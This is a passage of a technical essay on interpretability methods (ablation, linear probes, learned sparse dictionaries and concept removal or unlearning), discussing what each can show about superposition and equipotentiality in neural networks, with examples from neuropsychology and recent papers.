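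This evidence covers one task, with the answer read at a single word. Gong and colleagues found that the response grew as they removed more of the main heads, which fits either account.

Ahmad and colleagues also show that setting a neuron to zero may not remove the information it carries. If a neuron has the value 3 for a true statement and 5 for a matching false one, its neutral value is 4. The value for "true" is 1 below neutral and zero is 4 below, so zeroing the neuron signals "true" four times as strongly as usual. An ablation intended to remove information should use a neutral value, or at least compare several values.

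On either account, the later heads can produce "Mary" only because information about the sentence still reaches them from earlier layers. Their output is evidence that the model has another route to the answer, but not that each head held the answer before the damage.

### Harm to many abilities

If removing a part harms many abilities, the part probably helps represent several items. But a part can be essential to everything without representing anything, like a super weight, which produces the same enormous activation for every prompt. We can distinguish the two cases by changing one item at a time in the input and seeing whether the part's state changes.

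If an ablation causes broad harm, we still can't tell whether the representation is equipotential. Removing a piece of a hologram or a single Fourier coefficient can degrade the whole content, but only the piece of hologram can reproduce a coarse version of it. To distinguish the two cases, we have to read the removed part on its own.

### Farah, Medler and selective damage

Neuropsychologists have long drawn conclusions from the opposite pattern, in which damage harms one ability and spares others. They usually assume that the undamaged parts still work as they did before. *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain* (Farah, 1994) called this the *locality assumption* and argued that it is probably wrong in general. The backup heads in GPT-2 also violate it.

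One case Farah discussed was the selective loss of knowledge about living things. In *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*, Farah and McClelland (1991) describe patients who, after a brain infection, could identify everyday objects much better than animals and plants. Other patients had the reverse problem after strokes. These opposite impairments suggest but do not prove that the brain stores the two categories separately.

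Farah and McClelland built a network that had no such division. Its units for meaning were either visual, representing what things look like, or functional, representing what they do or are for. They first had students underline the two kinds of description in dictionary entries, which confirmed that appearance plays a larger part in the meaning of living things than of nonliving ones. Damaging the visual units mainly impaired the network's knowledge of living things, and damaging the functional units mainly impaired its knowledge of nonliving things.

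Losing visual units also made the network worse at retrieving the functions of living things, because visual and functional units supported each other's activity. Some patients had the same combination of problems.

Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, examined what the damaged units had been doing. They trained 20 networks with 16 hidden units to copy an eight-bit pattern, but to flip the last three bits whenever the first four were all 0 or all 1. They then set one hidden unit at a time to zero. In an average network, about five of the removals hurt the exceptions more and about four hurt the ordinary patterns more. The rest affected both about equally or had no effect.

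In the network analysed in detail, ten hidden units responded to single input bits, and removing them mainly harmed performance on ordinary patterns. Three responded to the exceptions, and removing them mainly harmed performance on the exceptions. The remaining three had no interpretable role, and removing them did little damage.

Medler and colleagues also trained networks to classify logical arguments. (LibreTexts gives 16 hidden units for the network used on this problem, but the original paper gives nine.) The table shows the errors that four of the removals caused in one of these networks.

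| Unit removed | "If … then" | "Or" | "Not both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| 5 | 192 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 192 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 5 responded to "not both" arguments, even though the network made no errors on them without it. Judging by errors alone would miss half of what unit 5 did and make units 5 and 6 look like separate modules for two kinds of argument. Unit 8 was unused, because removing it caused no errors and its activity had no detectable structure.

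Medler and colleagues concluded that different lesions can have opposite effects only if a network has some specialised units. This conclusion is closer to Farah's view than LibreTexts suggests. Medler and colleagues accepted that the strong form of the locality assumption is false, and Farah and McClelland's network also had specialised units, because its designers had separated visual units from functional ones.

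The result also depended on the type of unit. The network in the table used units that respond most strongly to an intermediate input. In a second network, whose units had the more usual S-shaped response, the link between a unit's structure and the total damage was not statistically significant. *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks* (Bowers, 2017) reports an earlier study in which networks of the first type, unlike those of the second, learned some local codes.

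Selective harm therefore doesn't rule out superposition, because unit 5 responded to two kinds of argument and removing it harmed performance on only one. Selective harm is evidence against equipotentiality for the harmed ability, at least given how the network itself reads the code. Without unit 6, for example, the eight remaining units couldn't handle "not both" correctly.

### Reading one property with a probe

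A probe leaves the network intact and tests what an outside observer could read from its activity. Olah's example is Thorpe's local code, in which each of 16 neurons represents one coloured shape. A probe can detect red by adding up the activity of the four neurons for red shapes. This probe is always right, but Olah doubts that the code has a "red" feature.

The probe would also score perfectly on a code with a dedicated neuron for red, where colour and shape have separate neurons, even though every neuron in the local code depends on both. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a code uses superposition.

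We can tell these cases apart by changing the activations along the direction the probe found. With a dedicated neuron for red, this changes the colour but not the shape. In the local code, it activates the neurons for all four red shapes instead of making one object red.

Suppose we keep only the four neurons for red shapes. The probe still detects red perfectly, using a quarter of the layer. But all four neurons are off for the 12 other objects, so they can't distinguish a blue square from a green circle. If the 16 objects are equally common, identifying one takes 4 bits, and these neurons supply only about 1.3 on average. A probe for red would not reveal this shortfall. To test for equipotentiality, we would need to train probes for every item on many subsets of the neurons and report the worst result.

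A failed probe doesn't show that content is missing either. The rewired harbour lamps encode the weather completely, but rain depends on whether lamps 2 and 3 differ. A linear probe for rain, which compares a weighted sum of the lamp states with a threshold, can be right for at most three-quarters of the equally likely weather reports.

*When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) draws the same distinction for edits intended to hide a property. If an edit only shrinks some directions in the activations, a new linear probe can compensate with larger weights. LEACE, a stricter method, aims to make the property unreadable by any linear probe. Even then, the paper treats a failed probe as a loss of linear readability, not as proof that the information is gone.

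### Learned dictionaries

Researchers use learned dictionaries to try to undo feature superposition. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) explains that if each input contains only a few of the many possible features, then under suitable conditions we can recover those features from the sum of their directions. A sparse autoencoder learns the directions and how to find the active ones at the same time.

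Researchers fit a dictionary to the full activation vector, so its success doesn't show how many features could be recovered from a fraction of the layer. In the earlier code with three features on two neurons, the right directions identify any single feature from both neurons, but features 2 and 3 can't be distinguished from neuron 1 alone. To test a larger layer, researchers would have to delete random neurons, fit a new dictionary to the rest and check which features it still found.

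The size of a learned dictionary isn't by itself evidence of feature superposition, because researchers choose the number of entries before training. They can fit 16,000 entries to a layer with 1,000 neurons whether or not the network represents that many features. For the dictionary to be evidence of superposition, its entries have to correspond to something in the network.

There is some evidence that learned dictionaries often find meaningful features. Klindt and colleagues cite an experiment in which people correctly picked the odd word out of a list 57 per cent of the time when the lists were built from the original word embeddings, and 71 per cent when they were built from sparse codes. Shi and colleagues report that tests of control over a specific task can distinguish trained dictionaries from random ones.

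Some commonly used scores for learned dictionaries reportedly stay high even when the dictionary's directions are random and never trained. A dictionary can reconstruct activations accurately and have entries that people find easy to interpret, yet recover known features poorly.

Some of the strange entries come from the training objective. Dorrell (2026) proves in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that an optimal dictionary has no entry that is active only when some other entry is also active. For example, if a dictionary had separate entries for "animal" and "dog", every dog would activate both. Training penalises active entries, so the penalty is lower if the "dog" entry includes the animal direction and the "animal" entry stays off for dogs. Someone reading the dictionary might then wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent dogs as animals.

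*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) compared learned directions with known ones and found that errors in the learned directions were the main problem. Replacing the autoencoder's quick method of finding active features with more careful methods couldn't make up for these errors. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that unique recovery requires conditions such as low overlap between directions, and that it is poorly understood whether trained dictionaries meet them.

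Learned dictionaries have also had mixed results in practice. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) reports an attempt to steer a model of astronomical images with 15 dictionaries, 13 of which did worse than a direction found by subtracting one average activation from another. Reconstruction accuracy didn't predict which dictionaries would work, and results varied so much between training runs that testing only one run could have supported either conclusion. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a March 2025 post in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it would give this research lower priority after negative results on practical tasks.

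I think a learned dictionary can support a claim of feature superposition if its entries outperform random directions and change the network's behaviour in the ways their labels suggest, but low reconstruction error alone is not enough.

### Removing a concept

The distinction matters in practice when someone wants to remove a concept from a network. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) defines ideal removal as changing the model's answer for the target concept without changing any other answer. Repetition makes the target hard to remove, and superposition makes it hard to do so without affecting other concepts.

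*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) isolated the first problem in small networks that represented 16 features in four dimensions. Features A and B were given opposite directions on the same axis. The detection scores for B below give the chance that an input with B scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Change to the network | Detection of B | Error on A |
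|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| Delete B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 |
| Train the output for B to stay low | 0.504 | 0.0203 |
| Then restore one number in that output | 0.820 | 0.0203 |

Deleting the direction removed B but more than doubled the error on A. Training the output preserved A but only hid B, since restoring a single bias made B detectable again. When Samanta and colleagues also let the earlier layer change, a linear probe could barely detect B, although more flexible predictors still found some trace of it.

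How much deleting one feature's direction damages another feature depends on how much their directions overlap. If two unit directions have dot product $\rho$, removing one leaves the other with $1-\rho^2$ of its squared length, which is all of it at right angles, three-quarters at 60 degrees and none when the directions are opposite. The two feature directions in the sum-and-difference code are at right angles, so we could delete one without harming the other feature. Losing a *neuron* harms both features because they share neurons. Feature superposition makes directions harder to remove cleanly, because deleting one also removes part of the others that overlap with it.

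A similar problem appears in language models. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six models on Wikipedia and varied how much of the training steered biology into a small group of components, from none to all of it. They used three methods to make each model forget biology. For the same amount of forgetting, the ordinary model suffered about four times as much damage to other subjects as the models with the best separation under two of the methods. Under the third, it suffered about 1.3 times as much, and the error ranges overlapped.

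This is good evidence that shared structure causes collateral damage, but Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the training may have changed other things about the models. They also measured how much the two subjects' activations overlap in the final layer, which is related to the sharing of parts but isn't a count of shared parts.

Content can also survive removal from one place. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports using LEACE to erase a measure of an object's spatial extent after the first block of a network. One attention step later, a linear probe could read the measure almost as well as before. LEACE guaranteed the erasure only for the average over all input positions, so the individual positions could still hold enough information to reconstruct it. The paper leaves open whether the network recomputed the same representation or made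 a different one.

A model that unlearns a fact in one language often retains it in others. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) found that unlearning mostly affected the language used, with some transfer between similar languages such as English and French. *Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026) reports that some facts that had become inaccessible in one language survived in languages left out of the unlearning. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) provides weaker evidence because, after English-only unlearning, one model's retention score was still 0.87 in English, compared with 0.98 to 1.00 in four other languages.

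The network could have a separate copy for each language, or it could have one shared store with several routes to it, with the unlearning blocking only the English route. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) supports the second explanation, because forgetting often spread at least partly to untargeted languages. Image generators also have several routes to a concept. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) found that models trained to forget "horse" could still draw one when the prompt mentioned a jockey, a saddle and a racetrack.

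To distinguish copies from routes, we need to know where the content was stored. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that researchers can't establish this just by using another localization method, since they would be checking one guess against another. Its testbed fixes the storage location before the model is trained on the data, so researchers can test a removal method against a known location.

The table sets out what each kind of result implies for the two properties.

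| Method | Result | Superposition | Equipotentiality | Useful control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Nothing changes | Open | Possible, but the part may be unused or later parts may compensate | Remove parts together and freeze later ones |
| Ablation | Many abilities suffer | Likely, unless everything depends on the part for another reason | Open | Change one item at a time and watch the part |
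| Ablation | One ability suffers | Open | Unlikely for that ability at that scale | Examine everything the part responds to |
| Probe | A few neurons reveal one property | Open | Open, because other content may be missing | Test every item on many subsets |
| Probe | The probe fails | Open | Open | Try a more flexible decoder |
| Learned dictionary | A few entries approximate each activation | Suggests feature superposition if the entries match more features than there are dimensions | Untested | Compare random directions, intervene and refit on subsets |
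| Concept removal | Other contents suffer | Likely | Open | Vary the sharing and keep the removal method fixed |
| Concept removal | The content returns | Open | Suggests repetition, but one store may have several routes | Fix the storage location in advance |
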